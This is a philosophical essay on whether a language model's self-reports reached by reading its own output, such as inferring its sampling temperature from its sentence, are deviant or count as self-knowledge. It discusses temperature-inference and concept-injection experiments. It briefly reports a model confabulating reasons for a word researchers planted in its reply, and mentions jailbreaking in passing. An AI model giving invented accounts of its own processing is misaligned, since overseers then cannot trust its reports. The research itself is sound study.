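# Whether self-knowledge gained through one's own outputs is deviant

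## Deviant causal chains and self-reports that pass through one's own output

Self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, thoughts and desires. Most philosophers since Descartes have held that it differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) notes how little they agree on what the difference is. People also learn about their own minds from evidence that anyone could observe. A woman may notice her scowl in the mirror, or hear an edge in her voice, and realise that the conversation has annoyed her. A language model, which produces text piece by piece, can do something similar when it reads back what it has written and then makes a statement about itself.

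A self-report is a statement that a system makes about its own states, dispositions or processes. Some self-reports depend on a loop through the system's output. An internal state affects what the system says, writes or does, the system then reads or perceives that output, and the report follows from what it finds there. Some researchers deny that such a report is introspection, while others accept the loop as long as it works. Behind the disagreement is a suspicion that the report, even when true, came about in the wrong way. The philosophy of action has a well-developed example of what "the wrong way" can mean.

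### The climber

According to the causal theory of action, a person acts intentionally when the beliefs and desires that give her a reason to do something also cause her to do it. Donald Davidson, the American philosopher most closely associated with the theory, described a problem for it in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but they did so by unnerving him, and he never chose to let go. Philosophers call such a route from reasons to movement a deviant causal chain.

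A causal chain can also deviate after the agent has acted. In a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The philosopher Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, uses John Bishop's distinction to separate this case from the climber's. The climber's chain fails between his mental states and his movement, so he performs no action. The gunman acts, since he fires on purpose, but his chain fails between the shot and the death.

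Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a desire to cause an action, and Keil defends his pessimism. Nothing in the laws of nature makes some causal chains normal and others deviant. Keil compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wanted them. If he is right, a chain is deviant only relative to something such as a plan or an expectation, and anyone who calls a chain deviant needs to say what it deviates from.

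The same problem arises in theories of perception and knowledge. Keil cites David Lewis's case of a person whose surroundings happen to cause a hallucination that matches them. The experience is accurate and the scene caused it, but the person does not see the scene. This case is closer to self-report than the climber case is, because the causal chain runs from a fact to a representation of that fact. A self-report can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an examiner asks a witness whether she is nervous and has her answer by pressing one of two buttons. Her nervousness makes her hand jerk onto "yes". The answer is true, and she would not have given it if she had been calm, but it does not express anything she knew about herself. The example involves no loop through her own output, so whatever makes a self-report deviant can occur without one.

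### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To add a token, it passes the text so far through its network, a long series of layers of arithmetic, and arrives at a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z_i*, its probability is

*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

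where *T* is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice will be. With only two candidates, scoring 2 and 1, the favourite has a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at 1.5 it falls to 66%. The system draws one token according to these probabilities (this is the sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the text as it now stands.

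Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that the context window, the text the model reads at each step, grows as the model writes and comes to consist largely of its own outputs. An internal condition that influences the model's choice of words leaves traces in that text. When the model later writes about itself, its input includes those traces, which any user can also see in the transcript.

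There is a second path that the user cannot follow, because each new pass through the network can draw on activations, the intermediate results the network computed for earlier tokens. A state may affect a later report through this internal path, through the text, or through both, and the report will often look the same in each case. To find out which path affected a report, experimenters have to interfere with one of them.

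### The argument from the observer's route

The case against loops through output can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

1. A self-report expresses self-knowledge only if a proper causal route leads from the state to the report.
2. A route through a system's own public output is a route that an outside observer could take too.
3. A route that an outside observer could take is not a proper route to self-knowledge. *(The disputed premise.)*
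4. Therefore a self-report that depends on a route through the system's own public output does not express self-knowledge.

Premise 1 generalises the lesson of the climber example, that it is not enough for the right cause to produce the right effect. Premise 2 is plausible for a transcript or a spoken sentence, but less plausible for a note that nobody else will ever see. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, the observer premise. Cases from language models, psychology, neurology and the philosophy of the extended mind test this premise.

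The view that self-knowledge gained through one's own outputs is deviant draws its appeal from the idea of privileged access. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines privileged access to one's mental states as being in a better position than anyone else to acquire knowledge of them. A woman sitting silently on a train knows that she is deciding what to cook for dinner, while the passenger opposite can only guess. The Stanford entry on self-knowledge distinguishes two claims, that self-knowledge is especially secure and that people sometimes reach it by a method nobody else can use to learn about them. On the orthodox view, which Comșa and Shanahan describe but do not adopt, the two go together because other people's access to my mind runs through the external world, where errors can arise, while my own access is direct. On this view, a person who learns of her mood from her own voice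 loses that advantage.

Researchers have turned the same idea into a test for language models. Under the definition in *Looking Inward* (2024), a fact that a model reports about itself does not count as introspected if a stronger second model, given the first model's training data and the same question, would also report it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the results so far as mixed on whether models have any access that an observer with the same behavioural data lacks. In one negative result it covers, models' stated judgements on questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical tracked their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

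Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher whose work lent support to behaviourism, thought the contrast between self and other was exaggerated. He wrote in 1949 that we eavesdrop on our own utterances much as we overhear other people's, and that our main advantage is that we are always present. Another encyclopedia article titled *Self-Knowledge* repeats the standard joke against this position, in which one behaviourist greets another with "You feel fine! How do I feel?" The joke works because nobody has to watch her own behaviour to find out that she is in pain. This refutes only the claim that behaviour is our *sole* source of self-knowledge. It doesn't support the observer premise, which makes the much stronger claim that behaviour is never a source of self-knowledge.

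The argument is also ambiguous about "self-knowledge". If the term means any knowledge of one's own states, however acquired, the observer premise is doubtful, because seeing one's scowl in a mirror seems a perfectly good way to find out that one is angry. If it means only knowledge that comes with privileged access, the premise is close to true by definition, but the conclusion is then only that loops through output confer no privilege, which a defender of loops can accept. The argument counts against the defender's position only if some loops fail to give any kind of knowledge, and whether any fail in this way depends on how particular loops work.

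### Four questions about the same report

A man sees his clenched jaw reflected in a shop window and thinks, "I'm angry." We can ask whether he knows he is angry, whether he knows it of himself *as* himself, whether he has introspected, and whether the causal route was deviant. Writers on self-report often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Whether a belief about oneself is knowledge depends on whether it is true and well founded. The Stanford entry on self-knowledge gives the example of Kate, whose therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes it. Her belief came from outside her, but it fails to be knowledge because it is false, not because of its source.

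Knowing something about oneself as oneself requires more than being accurate about the right person. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a society in which everyone has the letter "A" printed on the inside of their wrist and uses "A" to report their own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* explains that each such report refers to the speaker, but the speakers may not be thinking of the actions as their own. A system that reads a transcript and concludes that its author was confused is in the same position until it takes the author to be itself.

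That extra step can go wrong, except in judgements that philosophers call immune to error through misidentification. In such a judgement, one cannot be right that someone is in a state but wrong that the person is oneself. Coliva and Palmira (2024), in *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, give the example of a person who judges "my legs are crossed". If she is looking in a mirror, the legs may be Fred's. If she goes by the feeling in her own limbs, she cannot have confused herself with Fred, though her judgement may still be false because, for example, one calf is only brushing the other knee. Immunity also depends on a judgement's grounds. According to the Stanford entry on self-consciousness, "I am jealous" may be immune when based on introspection but not when based on a remark overheard from one's analyst, who may have been talking about another patient with the same surname.

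Self-reports that depend on reading one's own output are usually open to error through misidentification, since they assume that the reader produced the output, and someone else could have written it. Such a judgement can still be knowledge. A person who sees crossed legs in a mirror and takes them to be her own knows that her legs are crossed, if the legs are in fact hers and she has no reason to doubt it.

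Introspection is narrower than self-knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), few people would say that someone who learns of his anger by seeing his face in a mirror has introspected it. The entry lists three minimal conditions: the process must concern mental states, it must yield knowledge of one's own mind only, and its target must be present or only just past. Learning of one's anger from a reflection fails the second condition, because one could read a stranger's face in the same way. Many philosophers add that introspection must be direct, detect a state that already existed, or take some effort, but each of these is contested.

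Whether a language model's self-report counts as introspective depends on the definition. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires that a state's influence on the report not pass through the model's sampled outputs, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same condition. Comșa and Shanahan require only that the report be accurate and linked to the state by a causal process. The same report could therefore meet their definition and fail Lindsey's, so classifying a report as not introspective does not establish that its causal route was deviant. Nothing in the shop-window case suggests a deviant route, since the man's anger tightened his jaw, the glass reflected it, and he read the reflection correctly.

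### Indirect, external, inferential, deviant

Deviance is also easy to confuse with properties that often accompany it. A route is *indirect* if it passes through intermediate steps. It is *external* if some of those steps lie outside the person's body or the model's network. It is *inferential* if the subject reaches the conclusion by reasoning from evidence. It is *deviant* if the way it links cause to effect stops the effect from counting as action, perception or knowledge.

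| Case | Indirect | External | Inferential | Deviant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The climber's grip loosens | yes | no | no | yes |
| The pigs trample the victim | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Wet pavement shows that it rained last night | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Katherine works out that she wants another child | yes | no | yes | no |
| The man sees his clenched jaw | yes | yes | yes | no obvious sign |

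The Stanford entry on self-knowledge uses the pavement example to separate two kinds of indirectness. My awareness of the rain is epistemically indirect because I have to be aware of something else first, and metaphysically indirect because other things stand between the rain and my awareness of it. Awareness can be metaphysically indirect without being epistemically indirect. In David Armstrong's theory of "inner sense", a scanning mechanism in the mind carries information from a mental state to a belief about that state. The mechanism is an intermediate step, but the person need not know that it exists and infers nothing from it.

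In Krista Lawlor's example, Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" go through her head, and she does not know what to make of them. She imagines a newborn in her arms, notices that this makes her happy, and infers that she wants a second child. This is inference even though all of it happens in her mind. Richard Moran objects to accounts of this sort that a person who has to interpret herself is alienated from her own attitudes. If he is right, something is wrong with Katherine's relation to her desire, but it does not follow that the causal chain from the desire to her belief is deviant.

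In the literature on action, a causal chain can be deviant without leaving the body. Keil quotes Ralf Stoecker's story of a man who tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a substance that has no effect. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting settles his stomach. This case is plainly of the same type as the one with the pigs. If the boundary of the body makes so little difference to action, a critic of loops through output needs to identify some further fault, such as unreliability or luck, before a report's passage through the outside world can count against it.

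## A language model that infers its sampling temperature from its own sentence

Sampling temperature is a convenient test of the observer premise, the claim that a method an outside observer could also use is not a proper way to gain self-knowledge. It is convenient because engineers know exactly where the setting acts, and the path from there to a model's report about it is short. Comșa and Shanahan built their case for introspection in language models on this example. They queried Google's Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.0 between October and December 2024 and published their analysis in June 2025. They aimed to clarify a concept, so they present a few transcripts and do not measure accuracy.

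Their definition requires only that a self-report be accurate and causally linked to the internal state or mechanism it describes. They call the definition "lightweight" because it doesn't require immediacy, the idea that nothing stands between a mind and its own states. It fits theories on which people understand themselves by applying to their own behaviour the methods they use to understand other people.

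### The poem and the sentence

Comșa and Shanahan first asked Gemini 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model produced six rhyming lines and a six-step account of the process, from brainstorming to revision. The revision step included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. Some of its other claims can be read charitably. For example, it reported choosing an AABB rhyme scheme, and the rhymes in its opening lines did help cause the later ones. Comșa and Shanahan still reject the report. The model's training data contain many human descriptions of creative work, and they think the model was far more likely to be imitating these than describing anything in itself.

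The model produced the poem report, like the temperature report they accept, after it had text of its own to read, and parts of the report fit that text well. In another sample, the model correctly gave the poem's rhyme scheme as AABBCC, then claimed to have exchanged the words "massive" and "grand" while revising, though there had been no earlier draft. The model could learn the rhyme scheme by reading the poem, but it could not learn about revisions that never took place. A self-report is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The poem report lacks this grounding, because Gemini would presumably have described much the same revisions however it had composed the poem.

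People have no sampling temperature, so a model that reports its own can't be copying human self-reports. Nor had anyone trained Gemini to detect the setting. For this case Comșa and Shanahan used Gemini 1.0, whose outputs varied more across its temperature range of 0 to 2. They treated 0.5 as low and 1.5 as high. Simply asking the model to estimate its temperature mostly failed. It usually replied that it had no such setting, and sometimes it answered about body temperature instead. Telling it that it was a language model with a temperature setting helped a little.

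The model did better when it could read its own output. Comșa and Shanahan asked it to write a short sentence about elephants, judge from that sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low, and answer HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote of relentless hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", noted the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH.

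They count this as a minimal case of introspection because they can trace the whole chain. The temperature setting shapes the style of the sentence, the model reasons about that style, and the reasoning leads to the report. They add that the sentence and the reasoning could also be part of a hidden "inner monologue", like those newer models produce before they answer. The user would then see neither, although the chain from setting to report would have the same structure. Whether the chain is public can therefore depend on what the company chooses to display.

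### A right answer by the wrong route

Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge that the model's judgement is not always accurate. Their appendix gives ten further responses at the high setting, two of which end in LOW. They included those two deliberately, so the figures are not an error rate. Some of the correct answers come with strange reasoning. In one, the model calls the wording of its sentence "somewhat unambiguous" and concludes HIGH. In another, which is full of misspellings, it describes its sentence as specific and objective, which should point to LOW, but again concludes HIGH.

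Temperature could produce such answers even if the model's reading of its sentence played no part, because the final word is itself a sampled token. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model's score for LOW is always two points above its score for HIGH, whatever it has written. At a temperature of 0.5 it will answer HIGH about 2% of the time. At 1.5 it will do so about 21% of the time, because a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. When this model answers HIGH at a high temperature, its answer is true and the temperature helped to cause it. But the model is like the nervous witness whose hand jerks onto the "yes" button. This causal chain is deviant, even though it doesn't include the step that critics of loops object to, the reading of one's own output.

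An experimenter can rule out the shortcut by sampling the text at one temperature and the model's guess at another. Pesut, a contributor to an online forum, did this in an informal test of GPT-4. The model wrote stories at temperatures drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5, then guessed each setting, and Pesut sampled every guess at a temperature of 1. Over 200 stories, the correlation between the guesses and the true settings was about 0.62. For pairs of stories written at different temperatures, GPT-4 guessed higher for the one with the higher setting 73% of the time, counting ties as half. So it seems a model can sometimes get useful information about its temperature from the text, at least when the text is a whole story.

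### Estimating a temperature from ten tokens

A small invented example shows where the signal comes from. Suppose that at each of ten steps a network chooses among three tokens, and that its scores for them, which engineers call logits, are always 2, 1 and 0. The softmax formula then gives these probabilities:

| Token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice (logit 2) | 0.867 | 0.563 |
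| Second choice (logit 1) | 0.117 | 0.289 |
| Third choice (logit 0) | 0.016 | 0.148 |

A first-choice token is about 1.54 times as likely at the low setting as at the high one. A second-choice token is about 2.46 times as likely at the high setting. If the text contains nine first choices and one second choice, the evidence favours the low setting by 1.54⁹ / 2.46, or about 20 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two settings equally likely should now be about 95% confident that it was the low one. Six first choices, three second choices and one third choice would favour the high setting by about 10 to 1.

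This calculation requires the logits, which someone who has only the text does not know. The softmax formula uses the temperature only to divide the logits, so halving both leaves every probability unchanged. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1 produce text with the same statistics as logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 at a temperature of 0.5. This ambiguity matters in practice because many odd continuations suit a request for a strange sentence about equally well, so the request probably flattens a model's predictions. If the request reduced the logits to 2/3, 1/3 and 0, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would reproduce the right-hand column of the table exactly. A reader could not tell from the text's statistics alone whether the prompt was odd or the temperature high, however long the text was.

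The temperature can be estimated if the logits are known. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, derives the best estimate as the temperature at which the expected logits add up to the same total as the logits of the tokens that appeared. In the example with nine first choices and one second choice, the observed logits average 1.9, and the temperature that gives an expected logit of 1.9 is about 0.42. Mikhaylovskiy tested the method on small and medium-sized models, with texts of 200 tokens and temperatures from almost 0 to 2.4. When the model supplying the logits had also written the text, the estimates were mostly accurate. They were less accurate at both ends of the range, at the low end because different low temperatures produce the same text. When a different model supplied the logits, the estimates were often good if the two models came from the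 same family, but other pairs gave estimates that were consistently too high or almost unrelated to the true temperature.

Temperature acts on the logits after the network has computed them, so it affects the network's activations only through the tokens already drawn. Unless somebody tells the model its temperature, it can find out only through its output. But the activations may preserve something of what the network predicted at each step, and a model that compared those predictions with the tokens that appeared would have better evidence than a stranger who had only the text. The advantage would be modest, since anybody with a copy of the model could recompute the logits. Still, people who reject self-knowledge that loops through one's own output tend to overlook that it can rest on better access than an observer has.

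### The patient and the thermometer

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object to the lightweight definition. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping patient's temperature, then wakes her, shows her the thermometer and asks whether she has a fever. She reads it and answers correctly. Because her report is accurate and causally linked to her fever, she has introspected according to the lightweight definition, but intuitively she has not. Comșa and Shanahan might reply that the experimenter took the measurement, whereas Gemini wrote its own sentence. That would not help much, because the patient still would not be introspecting if she had taken her own temperature with the thermometer.

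Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition: an AI introspects when it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider with no inside information could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process may still make mistakes. A model would qualify if it could read its temperature from an internal configuration that an outsider could examine only with a probe that takes much more computation. A model that writes a sentence and judges its style does not qualify, because an outsider can prompt the model, read the sentence and judge the style with no more computation. They argue that hiding the sentence from the user makes no difference, since the outsider could get the same information by prompting.

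They want the stricter definition for a practical reason. Introspection would be valuable in AI because it could let researchers learn about a model without relying on external evaluators. If a model can discover about itself only what an evaluator would discover with the same method, its self-reports don't save any work.

This is a good reason to reserve the word "introspection" for something stronger, but not to call the weaker process deviant. The patient with the thermometer knows that she has a fever, and her method is excellent. The stricter definition also makes the status of a report depend on other people's equipment. If engineers invented a probe that needed less computation, a process that had counted as introspection would stop counting, even though neither the model nor the causal chain from its state to its report had changed. Whether a chain is deviant should depend on how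 it links cause to effect, which a new probe doesn't change.

### Crazy sentences at low temperatures

Song and colleagues also ran two experiments. The original Gemini models were no longer available, so in late June 2025 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Study 1 they asked each model for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). The model then judged its own temperature, as in the original test. They ran every prompt three times at each of 21 temperature settings from 0 to 2, for 567 trials per model.

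All four models nearly always answered HIGH if they had been asked to write a crazy sentence and LOW if they had been asked for a factual one, whatever the true temperature. The sentence's topic had a smaller effect: three of the four answered HIGH more often for the invented creatures than for elephants. As expected from the arithmetic, the models confused odd prompts with high temperatures. But unlike a reader who sees only the sentence, they also had the request in their input and could have allowed for it.

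Study 2 tested for privileged access by comparing three ways of judging the temperature of sentences written at 0.5 or below or at 1.5 or above. In self-reflection, the model judged its own temperature just after writing the sentence. In within-model prediction, the same model received the sentence and a description of the prompt, as though an unidentified language model had written the sentence. In across-model prediction, a different model received the same information. None of the three did better than chance, and self-reflection was no more accurate than prediction by another model.

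The chance-level scores follow almost directly from Study 1. High and low settings were about equally common for each type of sentence, so a model that answers HIGH to every crazy sentence and LOW to every factual one will be right about half the time. A score that pools all the sentences is therefore weak evidence about the plain ones, the kind Comșa and Shanahan had used. Pesut's result also suggests that the models might have done better with a longer sample and no instructions about style.

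Song and colleagues conclude that their results undermine the claim that a causal process leads from internal state to self-report. If they are right, the reports fail the lightweight definition too, because they aren't grounded in the temperature. The experiments are good evidence that this loop was unreliable in these models and gave no privileged access. They cannot show that a *reliable* loop would be deviant, because none of the loops tested was reliable.

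Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model might examine itself by running short programs, or gauge its uncertainty by sampling several answers and comparing them. A model with access to its own logits could run Mikhaylovskiy's calculation on a passage it had just written and report the result. For temperatures in the middle of the range, the report would usually be about right, and a different temperature would have led to a different report. An engineer could do the same calculation, so the model would not be introspecting by Song and colleagues' definition. But it would have learned its temperature by a method designed for that purpose, and nothing about the causal chain resembles the climber's loosened grip.

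### Responses in 2026

Researchers who revisited the case in 2026 argued mainly about definitions. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, side with Song and colleagues. They say a model has "strict privileged access" to a quantity when its internal states encode the quantity and the model can access it, but an observer with only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. Other models did no better than chance at inferring the temperature from the text, although Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues describe the experiments as showing that another model can infer it. Temperature fails the definition in those experiments because the model that wrote the sentence could not recover the setting either.

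Their own experiment removes the informative text by having a model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a classifier scores the model's activations, for positive sentiment in one version. The model sees the score and is instructed to raise it, but isn't told what it measures. Because the sentence is fixed, the model cannot raise the score by writing something more cheerful. Four models, each tested on three sets of sentences, showed only small and inconsistent effects. The experiment tests control over an internal state, which is harder than reporting one, so it is weak evidence about self-report. It does suggest that preventing a model from relying on its text does not necessarily reveal a better internal method.

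Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that introspection in the strong sense that interests them requires more than privileged access. The report must also come from a representation that is *about* another of the model's representations. They distinguish this from the view that people know their own states through the same inferences they make about others, which they call easier to satisfy and do not criticise. A model that reliably inferred its temperature from its own sentence would have self-knowledge of this inferential kind. A later paper, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), looks for shared computation between a model's decision and its report on that decision. This criterion is hard to apply to temperature, which takes effect only after the network has done its computation.

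New data will be hard to get from some leading models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 205 models, 33 of which don't let users set the temperature. These 33 include OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onwards.

### "Someone has a high temperature, but is it me?"

Greater reliability would not answer Zakharova's objection in *Missing the Subject*. She imagines a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and then judges, from its style alone, whether she was anxious or confident when she wrote it. The writer may well get it right, and her anxiety may well have caused the muddle on the page. But she is applying a general theory about anxious writing, which she could apply equally well to somebody else's paragraph. Zakharova holds that genuine introspection is immune to error through misidentification. A person who is aware of her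 hunger in the usual way cannot think that someone is hungry but wonder whether it is her. A model's inference from a text to a temperature lacks this immunity, because it leaves open whether the temperature was the model's own.

Comșa and Shanahan had noticed the related difficulty that any language model can take over another's conversation history and continue as if it had written the earlier turns. To reduce the problem, they kept the sentence and the verdict within a single response. This is only a partial remedy, since experimenters can also write part of a response and have the model continue it.

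A system might instead know which text is its own, because its software tags every token the model generates and the model can read the tags. If it finds its tag on a wild sentence, it can conclude that its temperature is high. This judgement still isn't immune to misidentification, because it depends on the identification "this text is mine", which a faulty tag could make false. But if the tags are dependable, the system has good reason to think the text is its own, and is no worse off than the person who sees her own crossed legs in a mirror.

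A different design would remove the need for identification by giving the model a scratchpad that only it can write to and having it judge its temperature only from what it finds there. Zakharova adopts the philosopher Alexandria Boyle's idea that immunity depends on "self-specifying" information, which does not leave open whom it concerns. A source can provide this by carrying information only about the subject. For example, a person who judges by bodily feeling that her arm is moving does not first have to establish whose arm she is feeling. The scratchpad would also carry information only about its subject, even though everything on it was the model's own output. By Zakharova's standard, judgements based on it would therefore have a good claim to immunity.

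The scratchpad example also shows that her argument combines two separate complaints. She objects that another system could *use* the same information, and that the information could be *about* another system. Only the second possibility creates a risk of misidentification. An engineer could read the model's scratchpad, and a physiologist could record the nerve signals from a person's arm, without giving the model any reason to wonder whose temperature it was or the person any reason to wonder whose arm it was. So being public does not in itself disqualify evidence as a basis for knowing something about oneself *as* oneself.

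Zakharova has two further arguments, neither of which depends on misidentification. She doubts that a language model contains any lasting subject that could introspect, because only a written record, which the model reads afresh at each step, connects one step of a conversation to the next. If so, the difficulty affects every self-report a model makes, including those not based on its own output. She also thinks the lightweight account is too permissive. She argues that if the states of a household heating system correlated closely with someone's moods, that person could "introspect" by checking the thermostats. Comșa and Shanahan's version does not have quite this consequence, because they require a causal link and a correlation might be a coincidence.

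A defender of Zakharova might say that no scratchpad is perfectly secure, and that the mere possibility of tampering reopens the question "is it me?" A fuller version of *Missing the Subject* describes a dispute over the same issue in humans. Gareth Evans imagined a deviant causal chain in which a person's brain receives signals about bodily position from somebody else's body. She judges that her legs are bent, but the bent legs belong to the other person. Sydney Shoemaker took the possibility of such cases to show that judgements of this kind rest on a hidden identification, and so were never immune. Evans replied that the person is not really using her sense of her own body, only a counterfeit of it, so her mistake does not count against judgements based on the real sense.

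If Shoemaker is right, a scratchpad that someone could tamper with would not give a model immunity to error through misidentification, but neither would the ordinary feeling of one's own limbs give a person that immunity. If Evans is right, a model deceived by a forged entry would be like the person with the crossed wires, but a model reading an entry it wrote would not. On both views, the crossed-wires case is faulty because the signals come from someone else's body, and a model that correctly takes a sentence to be its own has not made that mistake.

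## Injected concepts and the rule against using one's own outputs

A model can learn its sampling temperature only from text. Lindsey, a researcher at Claude's developer, Anthropic, studied the reverse situation by altering a model's activations, leaving its text unchanged, and asking whether it noticed anything. When scoring the answers, he excluded any that the model could have worked out by reading its own words.

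### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey sets four criteria for a report that shows introspective awareness: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. The first two together roughly match Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition. If a model says it is a transformer, the standard type of network for language models, only because it was trained to say so, its report is accurate but not grounded. Internality requires that the state's influence on the report not pass through the model's sampled outputs. Metacognitive representation requires that the model register that it is in the state before or while it says so, and not simply turn the state into words.

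Lindsey gives two examples of what internality excludes. In one, a user has jailbroken a model (tricked it into ignoring its safety training), and the model notices this from its own strange replies earlier in the conversation. In the other, researchers have made a model obsessed with a concept by altering its activations, and the model recognises the obsession after writing a few sentences. Both models are right about themselves, and in both cases the state caused the text that revealed it. Lindsey calls this ability "pseudo-introspective". He grants that it is important and useful in practice, but thinks it lacks the private quality people associate with genuine introspection.

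Another example explains the fourth criterion. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The report is accurate and grounded, and it satisfies internality because the state's influence did not pass through anything the model had written. Yet the model recognised nothing about itself until it had produced the word. The case resembles that of the nervous witness whose hand jerks onto the "yes" button. Of the reports on Lindsey's list, this one looks most like the product of a deviant causal chain, but internality does not exclude it because it involves no loop through output.

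### Injecting a concept

To inject the concept of bread, Lindsey first asks the model to tell him about bread and records its activations on the last token before the reply. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average. The remainder is a vector, a long list of numbers, which roughly represents what is special to bread. Next he tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on some trials, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, he adds the vector to its activations at one layer:

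*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the concept vector and *α* is the strength of the injection. Researchers call this technique steering. Control trials use the same prompt with no vector added.

The prompt is the same in both kinds of trial, and a model that opens its reply by reporting an injected thought has not yet written anything that could reveal the concept. It therefore cannot have learned of the injection from text, and the injection must have influenced those opening words through the activations. If the model had first written three sentences about loaves, it might have inferred the injection from them. For this reason, Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed detection before it mentioned the concept, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent.

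Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. They reported no injections in 100 control trials. If half of all trials contained an injection, a successful report would nearly always be true. But a trial without such a report would still have a 44% chance of containing an injection (0.4 / 0.9), so the absence of a report is almost useless for ruling one out.

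Lindsey checked whether injection makes models answer yes regardless of the question. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the rate of yes answers did not rise. He also tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected no injection. If injection had only made the model more likely to mention bread, it could then do so without claiming an injection, but Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

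In one trial, Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer. The model first denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", broke off, called this odd and then correctly reported the injection. Lindsey's scoring rule has to count the trial as a failure because the model may have learned of the injection from the stray word, but the report still seems to be respectable self-knowledge. In another failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. It had a similar clue in its text but didn't use it. Scoring the two trials alike is reasonable when testing whether the model can detect an injection without reading its own output, but would be odd in a general test of whether it knew its own state. The model may not have relied on the stray word in the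 first trial either, since the injection was still affecting its activations when it corrected itself.

### A word put in the model's mouth

Users can sometimes write part of a model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled the answer with a random word such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident. But when he added the vector for "bread" to the activations on the original sentence, Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as intended and made up reasons for having thought of it.

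Injecting the vector after the forced word had no similar effect, and Lindsey used vectors for unrelated words to check that the effect wasn't simply due to injecting something. The model was apparently comparing the word in the transcript with an earlier internal record of what it had been about to say. It needed the transcript to have a word to judge, but the transcript alone could not explain the change of verdict, because it was the same whether or not Lindsey had injected the concept.

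This experiment shows that the internality criterion rules out less than a ban on consulting one's own output would. The model's verdict is about a word in its apparent output, but the criterion allows the verdict because the injected state influences it through stored activations. The experiment also bears on Zakharova's worry that a model reading a text must first establish that the text is its own. Comparing the text with earlier activations could help the model do that.

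The comparison can also give the wrong answer. When the model accepts "bread" as intended, it is wrong about where the word came from, because Lindsey inserted it. The planted intention matches the word but did not cause it. Even an entirely internal check of this kind can therefore be wrong, because a match does not establish a causal connection.

### Detecting an injection and guessing "apple"

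Lindsey left open whether noticing an injection and naming its content depend on the same mechanism. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that they do not. They repeated his experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The rates below count only coherent replies, and each peak is the highest average at any injection layer.

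| Result | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of detection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Peak rate of correct identification | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, even with nothing injected. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect more near misses, though the scoring may have hidden some by counting any closely related word as correct.

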